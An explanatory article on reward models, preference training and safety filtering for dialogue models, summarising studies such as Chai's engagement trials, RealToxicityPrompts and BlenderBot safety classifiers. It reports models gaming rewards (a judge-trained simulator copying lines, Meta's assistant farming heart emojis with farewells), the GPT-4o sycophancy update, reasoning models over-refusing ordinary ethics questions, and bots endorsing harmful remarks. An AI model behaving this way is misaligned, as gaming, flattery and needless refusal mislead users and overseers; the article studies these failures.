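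$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(m + c)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\beta$ controls how closely training holds the model to its starting point. Before training, $m = -c$ and the loss is 0.69. The ranking is correct only when $m$ is above zero.

Suppose the rejected reply's log-probability starts 10 higher than the preferred reply's, a small gap for replies hundreds of tokens long, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If training cuts the gap to 1, the loss halves to 0.34, but the rejected reply is still 2.7 times as probable as the preferred one. The loss measures improvement over the starting model, so it can fall a long way before the preferred reply becomes the more probable one.

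In an experiment with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrong rankings when its loss on unseen data was lowest. With more training, the model began to overfit.

Even perfect training might not correct every pair. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer one reply, the ideal DPO model multiplies its odds against the other reply by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a 60% preference multiplies the odds by about 58, and an 80% preference by about a million. Reversing a log-probability lead of 10 requires a factor of about 22,000, so a 60% preference would not be enough. The real models also fell far short of this ideal. On the same preference data, the typical ideal accuracy after correcting for length was between 73% and 98%, depending on the model.

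Models with low ranking accuracy may still write good replies, because the pairs may contain replies that the model would almost never produce, and users only see what it does produce. Chen and colleagues point out that a model could also learn to rank pairs well and still write poor text. During Pythia's training, its ranking accuracy at first rose along with the share of its replies that an automatic judge preferred to a baseline's. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while that share fell.

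*A Probability--Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* looked instead at replies that a preference-trained model had written. The researchers drew two replies to each of 1,000 prompts from a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. They compared each reply's score from a reward model with its log-probability under the model before preference training.

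Across individual replies, the correlation was positive, at 0.38. Across large batches of replies, the correlation between average log-probability and average reward was −0.93. The reversal follows from the form of an ideally trained model $q_+$:

$$\log q_+(y) = \log p(y) + \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(y) - \log Z$$

Here $p$ is the model before preference training, $r$ is the reward, and $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Large random batches from $q_+$ all have nearly the same average $\log q_+$, so a batch with a lower average $\log p$ must have a higher average reward. This happens even if more probable replies tend to have higher rewards individually, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

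In the experiment, higher temperatures produced batches with less probable replies and higher average rewards. However, a reward model supplied all the scores, and people might have objected to replies it scored highly. The individual replies also answered many different prompts, so differences between prompts may explain some of the positive correlation.

### Ratings of recent assistants

Some recent research still uses low perplexity as a proxy for quality. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) includes it as one of several measures because incoherent replies tend to have higher perplexity. It scores text with a different model from the one that produced it, which at least prevents a model from scoring well just because it assigns high probability to its own text. Perplexity can detect garbled replies, but it misses loops and stock phrases because their perplexity is very low.

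*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined which features of AI responses correlate with higher ratings, controlling for the prompt, the model that wrote the response and the response's position on the screen. For measured features such as length, the figures show the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase.

| Feature | Difference in rating |
|---|---|
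| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Cautious wording | +0.05 |
| Refusals or disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings, and longer replies have a lower probability as a whole. Coherence, the quality that probability seems to predict best, had a much weaker association with ratings. This could be because most responses from current assistants are already coherent, so coherence does little to distinguish good responses from bad ones. These associations do not show that padding a response would raise its rating, because longer responses may contain more of what the user asked for.

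An average rating can also hide differences in taste. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 ratings and preferences for responses to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. Scores from language models, reward models and language models acting as judges all matched people's ratings less well when the raters disagreed, even if the responses were of similar quality overall. If half of all puppy owners loved the joke about chewed shoes and half hated it, its average rating could equal that of a reply everyone found acceptable, and a score that predicted this average perfectly would match no owner's opinion of the joke.

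## Choosing replies with a learned model of human preference

Ratings, votes and users' behaviour can show how much people like each reply, which likelihood training leaves out. Developers use this information to train a reward model, which scores a possible reply by how well people are likely to receive it in that conversation. In best-of-N sampling, the program draws several replies from the dialogue model and sends the one with the highest score. In preference training, developers change the dialogue model so that high-scoring replies become more probable.

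### Learning from Reddit votes

Reddit users give a great deal of feedback on comments by voting them up or down and by replying to some and not others. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) used this feedback to train a set of reward models. Raw counts are a poor guide to quality because early comments and comments in popular forums attract more votes and replies. When comparing human replies, the researchers therefore used only pairs that answered the same comment, were posted within an hour of each other, and differed clearly in the amount of feedback they received. The 133 million training pairs also included some that paired a human reply with a random or machine-generated one.

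The trained models gave generic replies low scores. For the message "I love NLP!" (natural language processing), "Me too!" scored lowest of five replies on predicted upvotes, direct replies and discussion length. "Can you tell me how it works?" scored highest for discussion length, and a link to a free textbook scored highest for upvotes.

The table shows how often each method picked the better of two replies. Guessing would score 50%. The Reddit column uses pairs of human comments, and the one with more upvotes counts as better. The last column uses 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies, with five people judging each pair.

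| Method | Reddit upvotes | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the reply given the message | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| Perplexity of the message given the reply | 56.0% | 54.8% |
| Feedback models | 68.3% | 62.9% |
| Feedback models combined with a human-likeness model | 66.6% | 79.2% |

The perplexity of the reply given the message predicted upvotes no better than guessing, even though the model used to compute it, DialoGPT, was trained on Reddit. The perplexity of the message given the reply, which MMI reranking also uses, did slightly better, at 56%. Most Reddit comments make sense, so these results are good evidence that a reply's probability is a poor predictor of which of several sensible replies people will like.

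The feedback models did less well on machine-written replies, probably because they were trained only on comments written by people, which were seldom nonsense. Gao and colleagues corrected this by multiplying each feedback score by another model's estimate that the reply was human-like. They report no result for the human-likeness model alone, so it is unclear how much of the 79.2% comes from feedback. But a good score evidently needs both feedback and human-likeness, much as Bayes' rule multiplies the frequency of a reply by the chance that people approve of it.

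### Turning comparisons into scores

Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a person sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that each reply $y$ has a hidden score $r(y)$ and that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one reply to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it in a form equivalent to

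$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\bigl(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If one reply scores one point higher than the other, the reward model predicts that a person will choose it 73% of the time. With a three-point difference, the figure is 95%. The loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the preferred reply scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. This is also maximum-likelihood training, but the model predicts which reply people choose rather than which words they write.

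The best-known example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine replies to each prompt. Ranking nine replies gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. When one group of contractors was left out at a time, reward models trained on the other groups' rankings predicted the missing group's choices 69.6% of the time, nearly as often as another contractor would have.

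### Sending the best of several samples

Suppose a dialogue model can give only three replies to the message "What should I cook tonight?": "I don't know", "Maybe pasta" and "Tacos, and invite me". Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the invented rewards here mean that people prefer "Maybe pasta" to "I don't know" 73% of the time, and "Tacos, and invite me" to "I don't know" 95% of the time.

| | Reward | Model's probability | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
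|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0 | 70% | 24% | 0.3% |
| "Maybe pasta" | 1 | 25% | 57% | 44% |
| "Tacos, and invite me" | 3 | 5% | 19% | 56% |

The program sends "I don't know" only if every sample is "I don't know", which happens 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the time with four samples. It sends "Maybe pasta" if no sample mentions tacos (0.95⁴, or 81%) and at least one mentions pasta, which leaves 81% − 24% = 57%. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general formula:

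$$P_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

Here $F(y)$ is the chance that a single sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the chance that it scores lower.

They also prove that the best of $N$ samples beats a single ordinary sample at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time. Each of the $N+1$ replies is equally likely to be the best, so the single sample wins with probability $1/(N+1)$. Four samples can therefore win at most 80% of the time, and 16 samples at most 94%, but generating 16 takes four times as much computation.

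Best-of-N can only choose from the replies that the dialogue model samples, however highly the reward model would score others. It makes a reply at most $N$ times as probable as it was under the dialogue model, so with 16 samples, a brilliant reply with a probability of one in a million has at most a 16 in a million chance of being chosen.

### Retraining with a penalty for change

Preference training removes the need to draw extra samples during each conversation. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. To stop the model from drifting too far, developers subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence. If $p$ is the dialogue model before preference training and $q$ the model afterwards, training tries to maximise

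$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\bigl[r(y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible $q$, which appeared earlier in logarithmic form, multiplies each original probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$q_+(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{q_+(y)}{p(y)} + \beta\log Z$ into the objective. The $p$ terms cancel and leave $\beta\log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $q$ to $q_+$. The first part is fixed, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $q$ equals $q_+$.

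For the three replies about dinner, the optimum looks like this.

| | Original model | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 70% | 52% | 29% | 3% |
| "Maybe pasta" | 25% | 31% | 29% | 8% |
| "Tacos, and invite me" | 5% | 17% | 42% | 89% |

With $\beta$ at 1, "I don't know" keeps its weight of 0.7 because its reward is zero. "Tacos, and invite me" has a reward of 3, so its weight rises from 0.05 to 0.05 × e³, or about 1.0, and it becomes the most probable reply. "I don't know" was originally 14 times as probable, but the three-point difference in reward outweighs that when $\beta$ is below about 1.14. Even a program that always sends the most probable reply would then send "Tacos, and invite me".

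This formula depends on how large the scores are, whereas best-of-N uses only their order. If the reward for the tacos reply were 30 instead of 3, the best-of-N column would stay the same, but the retrained model would rarely give any other reply.

The formula also cannot raise the probability of a reply that the original model gives a probability of zero. In practice, a very low probability is almost as bad. At $\beta$ = 1, a reply with a probability of one in a billion would need a reward of more than 20 to become more likely than "I don't know", and training would probably never sample and score it.

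Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula to express the reward in terms of the model's probabilities. $Z$ cancels when the rewards of two replies are subtracted, so the difference depends only on how much training has changed the replies' relative probabilities. Their method, DPO, puts that difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, so it needs no separate reward model.

### When the reward misses something

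*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) shows what can happen without the penalty. The researchers put more than 40 dialogue models online and recorded 14,232 exchanges with users. Few users used the buttons to vote on replies, so the researchers built most of the reward from signs in the conversation, such as positive sentiment, the number of "ha"s, how much the user typed and whether the bot asked a question.

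Without a KL penalty, the retrained bot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, writing lines such as "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting." Adding the penalty made its sentences more realistic and its tone polite and cheerful.

The penalty made the language plausible but couldn't make the reward a good measure of quality. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) repeated the work with about 45,000 exchanges, and 80 crowdworkers chatted with the resulting bots. Ratings ran from 1 to 7. The last column combines signs of enjoyment in the users' messages, and higher is better.

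| | Quality | Diversity | Positive signs from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training only | 2.65 | 4.05 | −0.04 |
| Reward, no penalty | 1.30 | 1.15 | 0.01 |
| Reward with penalty, version 1 | 2.23 | 2.65 | 0.10 |
| Reward with penalty, version 2 | 1.98 | 2.30 | 0.25 |

The bots with the penalty drew more positive reactions than the likelihood-trained bot but got worse ratings. The difference in quality is within the margin of error for version 1, but the difference in diversity is too large to dismiss. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small set of recorded conversations led the bots to repeat whatever had earned a high reward there. They also found that the replies users upvoted did not score higher than others on conversation length or specificity, two of the most common proxies for engagement.

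OpenAI had better data and a much stronger starting model. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's replies to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. GPT-3 was easy to beat because it had learned only to continue text. InstructGPT also won about 73% of the time against a model of its own size that had learned only from contractors' example replies. Most of the prompts asked for a piece of writing or an answer, and only 8.4% were chat, so the results concern helpfulness more than enjoyable conversation.

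Ouyang and colleagues also found that when they trained a model on the example replies, its loss on unseen examples began to rise after one pass through the data. Further passes still improved its reward scores and human ratings, so they trained for 16 passes. Choosing the version with the lowest loss, and so the highest likelihood, would have meant choosing one that people liked less. Their final method still included some ordinary likelihood training on web text, because reinforcement learning alone had made the model worse at some standard language tasks.

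### The Chai experiments

Irvine and colleagues applied the idea to an entertainment chatbot on Chai's app, where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The dialogue model was GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, which Chai had fine-tuned on novels and other literature. The researchers judged replies by what users did after receiving them, instead of paying contractors to rank them.

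One reward model predicted whether the user would keep talking after a reply, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to get a new one, and a third predicted both. All three were versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of the chatbot, GPT-J. For each turn, GPT-J produced four replies and the app sent the one with the highest score, so the chatbot's parameters never changed.

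The researchers randomly assigned new users to a chatbot with one of the reward models or to the same chatbot without one, and followed them for 30 days. Retention is the share of users still chatting on day 30. Each figure is a change relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
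| Continue | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, so choosing by conversation length would have meant choosing the worst model for retention. The model that barely lengthened conversations improved retention twice as much. The paper's abstract says that an increase of up to 70% in conversation length translates into the 30% increase in retention, but this table shows no such relationship.

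A plausible explanation is that people who ask for a new reply are judging one particular reply, whereas people stop chatting for many reasons, such as arriving at work. A bot can also prompt another message by asking a question, without giving the person a reason to come back next week. But requests for a new reply fell by about the same amount in all three groups, so they don't explain the differences in retention either.

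The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 percentage points, so the combined label's lead over the "no new reply" label could be due to chance. The paper also gives only relative changes. If 10% of users would have remained after 30 days without the change, a 30.3% increase would raise that to about 13%.

Conversation length is a particularly awkward measure on this app. On one day in October 2022, half of the 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, while 0.1% had more than 5,000. A few very long conversations could dominate the average, so the researchers counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. A bot that extended a conversation from 90 messages to 110 would therefore remove it from the average. Users who didn't pay could also send only 70 messages a day, which ended some conversations however good the replies were.

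Explicit ratings were even less useful as a target. Users gave four stars, the maximum, to 84.3% of the replies they rated. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, within the margin of error. One that predicted three stars or more lengthened them by 9.8%, so avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding perfect ones.

### How much the Chai results can support

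Each tenfold increase in the number of training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold increase in the size of the reward model added about five. Drawing 16 replies instead of four added another 13.6%, but took four times as much computation. Delaying every reply by two seconds made conversations 6.1% shorter, so waiting for a better reply can offset some of its benefit.

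The dialogue model also mattered. Irvine and colleagues chose novels as training data because ordinary conversations had given bland replies. Novelists perhaps leave out most dull exchanges, but the paper includes no measured comparison between the two kinds of data. Without a reward model, a version of GPT-J fine-tuned by another group kept users talking 16.4% longer than Chai's own. Adding the reward model raised this advantage to 54.3%, so the two improvements roughly added up.

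The paper is unfinished. It describes one setting as giving "a further X% improvement", limits a dataset to "X M samples", prints the same table twice and contains a note about adding a line to explain a result. These faults don't affect the main table, but they are a reason for caution about the smaller results. Chai also ran the tests on its own app and sells subscriptions to the people in them. A company has good reason to want accurate retention figures, and randomly assigning thousands of users is a strong design. However, the figures measure what Chai wanted from its users, not whether more time with the bot was good for them, which is a separate question of safety.

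Meta's later work suggests that such signals remain hard to use. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI assistant would react to a reply with a heart emoji. Users did so for about one message in 1,000. Across ten versions of the assistant that Meta had not trained for hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the real rate of heart reactions. Training the assistant to score highly on the reward model then raised that rate by 28% in a live test.

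The assistant became more bubbly, and with too much of this training it began to end replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so saying goodbye is a sensible way to get them. People might call both hearts and Chai's continuation label measures of engagement, but the same farewell would probably count as a failure under Chai's label.

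*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer successor to the Chai system, for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found users' behaviour too noisy to be the main reward and relied mostly on trained annotators, who compared how engaging replies were. The team used predictions of whether users would continue or give a thumbs-up only to help select training examples. The annotators also flagged stock phrases that recurred across conversations. The team filtered out pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to score replies higher just for being long.

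In week-long live tests, seven of the eight versions that Meta released beat the version they were compared with. The best results were an 8.8% increase in the breadth of engagement and a 19.4% increase in its depth. These gains cannot be attributed to the reward model alone, because the models improved in several ways at once, including how well they followed a character's description.

### When predicting people is the goal

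Some systems are built to imitate people, for example to stand in for users when developers test a chatbot. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) compares two ways of training a three-billion-parameter model to produce the next line of an everyday conversation. The first is ordinary likelihood training on the real lines. The second is reinforcement learning, where the reward is a score from a second language model, the judge, for how well each generated line matches the real one in meaning and information.

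They also tried each method with and without "thinking", where the model writes out reasoning before the reply. In the likelihood version, training rewarded the reasoning only if it made the real line more probable. Two people then compared generated lines with real ones, without knowing which was which, for 100 conversations per model. The log-probabilities are for real lines from conversations outside the training data, and values closer to zero are better.

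| | Log-probability of real line | Preferred to the real line |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Likelihood | −1.72 | 47.3% |
| Likelihood, with thinking | −1.24 | 49.8% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with thinking | −10.2 | 0% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training while the model got worse at predicting people's replies. If the log-probabilities are averages per token, as seems likely, the judge-trained model with thinking had a perplexity of about 27,000, against 35 before training. It wrote long, over-accommodating replies full of reassurance. It also gamed the judge by repeating recent lines word for word and offering several possible replies in brackets. Likelihood training brought the model's score close to 50%, the score a perfect imitation would get.

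With only 100 conversations, the difference between 47.3% and 49.8% is not meaningful, and even the improvement over the untrained model is less certain than it looks. The failure of the judge-trained models is much clearer, since they won no comparisons.

This is still weak evidence against reward models in general. The judge had not been trained on human ratings, and it was the same small model that was being trained. Gandhi and colleagues found that the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that they considered too expensive to use. They also set the KL penalty very low, at 0.01 or less. In the dinner example, a $\beta$ of 0.01 would let a one-point difference in reward outweigh almost any difference in probability, so the penalty did little to keep the model's language normal.

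In the human comparison, people were told to choose the more natural and appropriate line, although the paper's summary describes them as choosing the more human-like one. The comparison therefore measured a kind of preference, which is slightly different from imitation, and likelihood training did better on that too. However, the conversations were short and everyday, so a natural reply was most of what anyone would want, and people were not asked which speaker they would rather keep talking to.

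The better objective depends on what the model is for. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. An assistant should be able to describe the misconception but should not state it as true in half of its answers. A model that simulates the population should state it half the time, and rewarding correct answers would make the simulation less accurate. Similarly, a good simulation of 100 people hearing about a puppy has to include the 50 who write "That's nice" and the 15 who write "Dogs smell".

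The KL penalty lets developers choose how far to move from imitating human replies towards maximising the reward model's score. With a very large $\beta$, the optimum is the original model, which reflects how often people give each reply. With a very small $\beta$, it is whatever the reward model scores highest. A company might reasonably want a chatbot trained on preferences and a simulated user trained on likelihood to test it. If the developers also trained the simulated user for approval, it might respond enthusiastically to every message, and the test would not reveal which replies bore real people.

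## How probability and engagement relate to the safety of replies

A model that has perfectly learned the replies in the puppy example writes "Dogs smell" 15% of the time, as people do. It would do the same if the reply were dangerous, because likelihood training has no term for harm. A model trained on public conversation therefore learns to produce insults and bad advice at roughly the rate people do. Even if only one reply in 100 is offensive, a conversation with 20 replies from the bot has an 18% chance of containing at least one offensive reply.

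### Toxic text from ordinary prompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) made a widely used early measurement of toxic language model output in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, split each in half, gave the first halves to several language models, and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. They scored the text with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely people are to find a comment rude or disrespectful, and counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

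| | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 87% | 50% |

The rate for a single continuation is much lower. If all the non-toxic prompts were equally risky, GPT-2's 48% would correspond to about 2.6% per continuation, and its 88% to about 8%. The true averages are probably higher, because some prompts are much riskier than others. With no prompt, the figure was 33% over 25 continuations, or about 1.6% each. By the same measure, 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training text were toxic. Comparing whole documents with 20-token snippets is rough, but GPT-2's output doesn't seem to have been more toxic than its training text.

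Gehman and colleagues warn that tools like Perspective overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities or uses African American English.

Training a model to follow instructions after pre-training reduces toxicity, though proportionally less when the prompt is toxic. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, with Meta's instruction-trained version. The toxicity rate fell from 20.3% to 2.6% on non-toxic prompts and from 98.8% to 62.8% on toxic ones. The paper describes these rates as average scores, but the rates for toxic prompts exceed the maximum scores it reports for them, so the rates are probably the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation.

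Training for another purpose can undo some of the improvement. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction-tuned models with reasoning models made from them, using 1,200 toxic prompts. The table gives their average toxicity scores.

| | Neutral instructions | Told not to be toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned models | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| After reinforcement learning for reasoning | 31.4% | 20.9% |
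| After imitating written-out reasoning | 41.9% | 40.9% |

The damage to the models in the last row seems more general, since they also refused to answer 83% of ordinary questions about right and wrong, up from 0.5%. Kini and colleagues found that models whose probabilities had moved further from the original model's, measured by KL divergence, often behaved worse. The developers had rewarded good reasoning, and the reward included nothing to preserve the models' other behaviour.

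### When the most probable reply is harmful

A hostile message makes a hostile reply more likely, because people's conversations go that way. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers label 2,000 Reddit threads. People's replies agreed with 42% of the offensive comments but only 13% of the inoffensive ones. DialoGPT and GPT-3 were also almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one.

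Baheti and colleagues suspect that Reddit users who dislike an offensive comment tend not to reply to it. If so, agreement is more common in the replies than among readers. Likelihood training cannot correct for this, because readers who don't reply leave no text to learn from.

Cautious decoding removes harmful replies that are improbable in context. Top-k sampling with *k* = 2, for instance, would never send "Dogs smell" to the puppy's owner. But it doesn't prevent harm when the most likely reply is the harmful one, which can happen even if most people would object. Suppose someone writes, "I feel fine, so I've stopped taking my heart pills." Ten per cent of people reply "Good for you", and the other 90% object in thousands of different ways, each accounting for less than 0.1% of replies. A perfect model would give the reply "Good for you" 10% of the time if it sampled without restriction,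 but every time if it always picked the most probable reply.

These numbers are invented, but early chatbots did give replies of this kind. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) describes a test in which a user says they go to the park to take people's things when nobody is looking. BlenderBot answered, "That sounds like a lot of fun. Do you have any pets?" DialoGPT answered, "That sounds like fun." Bland replies like these and "That's nice" often agree with the user, so they are unsafe when the user's remark is unsafe.

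Xu and colleagues also ran a safety classifier, a model trained to recognise offensive text, on replies to Reddit conversations. It flagged 16.5% of the replies people had written and 19.3% of those from a model trained only on Reddit. That model appears to have used beam search, which favours probable replies, but this evidently did not make it safer than the people it had learned from. After the model was fine-tuned on the crowdworkers' politer conversations, the classifier flagged 10.0% of its replies.

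### Filters and classifiers

Early builders mostly dealt with harm outside the likelihood objective, by removing offensive examples before training, checking messages afterwards, or both. Google filtered the social media conversations it used for Meena, and Xu and colleagues note that Meena also relied on a separate classifier to detect unsafe language.

Blocking bad words is the simplest check, but it has little effect. When Xu and colleagues stopped BlenderBot from using any word on a list, the share of flagged replies fell from 10.0% to 9.1% with one list and to 7.9% with another. The bot could still be offensive in ordinary words. DialoGPT learned to be offensive without swearing because its developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data. Baheti and colleagues found that only 3% of its offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 66% of Reddit users'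 offensive replies.

Filtering the training data with a classifier worked better. Xu and colleagues trained small models on Reddit with and without the exchanges that a classifier labelled unsafe, about 30% of the total. Filtering cut the share of flagged replies from 15.9% to 5.8%. Perplexity on everyday conversation barely changed, from 17.3 to 17.2, so perplexity alone would not have revealed the improvement. But a model trained without examples of abuse may not respond to it appropriately. Xu and colleagues point out that such models often copy their input, including insults.

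A classifier can instead check the user's messages and the bot's replies while the bot is running. If either looks unsafe, the program sends a prepared line. To train a better classifier, the researchers paid crowdworkers to provoke chatbots into saying something offensive and to mark the offensive replies. They also tried training the model itself to respond safely by replacing unsafe replies in its training data with a change of subject.

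The table shows how the main methods did on 180 conversations designed to provoke the bot. The last column comes from separate, ordinary conversations, where raters said which speaker they would rather talk to for a long time.

| | Acceptable replies when provoked | Preferred to ordinary BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | 55.0% | – |
| Change of subject built into training | 75.6% | 46% |
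| Classifier for sensitive topics | 73.3% | 37% |
| Standard safety classifier | 87.2% | 45% |
| Classifier trained on provocations | 94.4% | 47% |
| Last classifier plus sensitive topics | 96.6% | 51% |

Only the 37% differs significantly from an even split. The best single classifier therefore made the bot much safer without clearly reducing engagement, probably because it interrupted only 0.3% of the bot's turns in ordinary conversation. The topic classifier, which steered the bot away from subjects such as politics, religion and medical advice, interrupted 8%. The more frequent interruptions do not seem enough to explain its lower rating, because a combination of the topic classifier and the standard one also interrupted 8% but tied with ordinary BlenderBot. Xu and colleagues could not explain the difference.

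The 94.4% figure is somewhat inflated, because that classifier was trained on the same kind of provocation used in the test. People who attack a bot in a new way would probably succeed more often.

The content of the substitute reply also matters. The researchers compared two versions of the built-in method. One apologised and said it was not sure what to say, and raters preferred ordinary BlenderBot to it by 60% to 40%, a significant difference. The other suggested a random new topic, such as paddleboarding, and did about as well as ordinary BlenderBot. The developers added the apology deliberately, but people disliked it because it was generic.

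### Chai's moderation study

Raters in a short test may not behave like customers. Chai, whose reward-model experiments appear in the previous section, tested the effect of moderation on its own users (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, 2023). It assigned separate groups of new users to five chatbots and counted how many came back after 30 days.

All five started from GPT-J fine-tuned on novels. Some versions were also trained on "edits", which are users' rewrites of the bot's replies. A classifier for toxic comments estimated the probability that each reply was unsafe, and the safety score is one minus the average of these probabilities. Retention is relative to the first chatbot.

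| Chatbot | Safety score | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Novels only | 50.5% | – |
| 2. Chatbot 1 plus safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| 3. Chatbot 2 plus edits judged safe | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| 4. Chatbot 2 plus all edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| 5. Chatbot 4 with a filter on its replies | 62.2% | +34.5% |

Safety and retention rise together across the first three chatbots, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of training rises too. Chatbots 3 and 4 make a better comparison because both learned from edits, and the less safe of the two kept more users. Chatbot 5 is chatbot 4 with a filter added, and in that pair the safer bot kept more users. Each gap is about seven percentage points.

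Both results can be true, because removing unsafe edits from the training data also removes whatever else users liked about them, while a filter on the output rejects only the worst replies. Either gap could also be mostly noise, since the paper gives no margins of error or numbers of users. If the margins were as wide as the 4.5 points in Chai's reward-model trial, a seven-point gap between two groups would be barely distinguishable from chance.

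Lu and colleagues put the best level of safety between 62.2% and 70.2%. These are the scores of chatbots 5 and 3, which also differ in training data and moderation method, so the study cannot locate an optimum between them.

All the researchers worked for Chai, which earns money when users stay, so the company had an interest in the answer. The conclusion that light moderation is good for business but heavy moderation isn't would suit most companies in its position. The researchers say they take an "unbiased stance". They also left the average reply length as "X tokens", the same kind of unfinished detail as in Chai's other paper. The study is still useful evidence that a filter doesn't have to drive users away, but weak evidence that safety attracts them.

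In *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023), some of the same researchers used an even cruder measure, the share of words in users' conversations that appeared on a list covering hate, self-harm, sex and violence. They concluded from its decline that their model was safe to deploy. Xu and colleagues' experience with word lists is a good reason to doubt that conclusion. The reply "Good for you" to the person who has stopped taking heart pills contains no listed word, and a classifier for toxic comments would probably pass it too.

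### Harm that users approve of

Insults probably drive many users away, so a company that wants engagement has some reason to remove them. Flattery and encouragement can harm users who enjoy them, and the company then can't detect the harm by measuring engagement. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

The best-documented case in a commercial product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI noticed the problem over that weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, 28 April.

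Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that votes can favour agreeable replies, and that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company published no experiment that separated the effect of the votes from that of the other changes, such as those to ChatGPT's memory of users, so the votes are a plausible but unproven cause.

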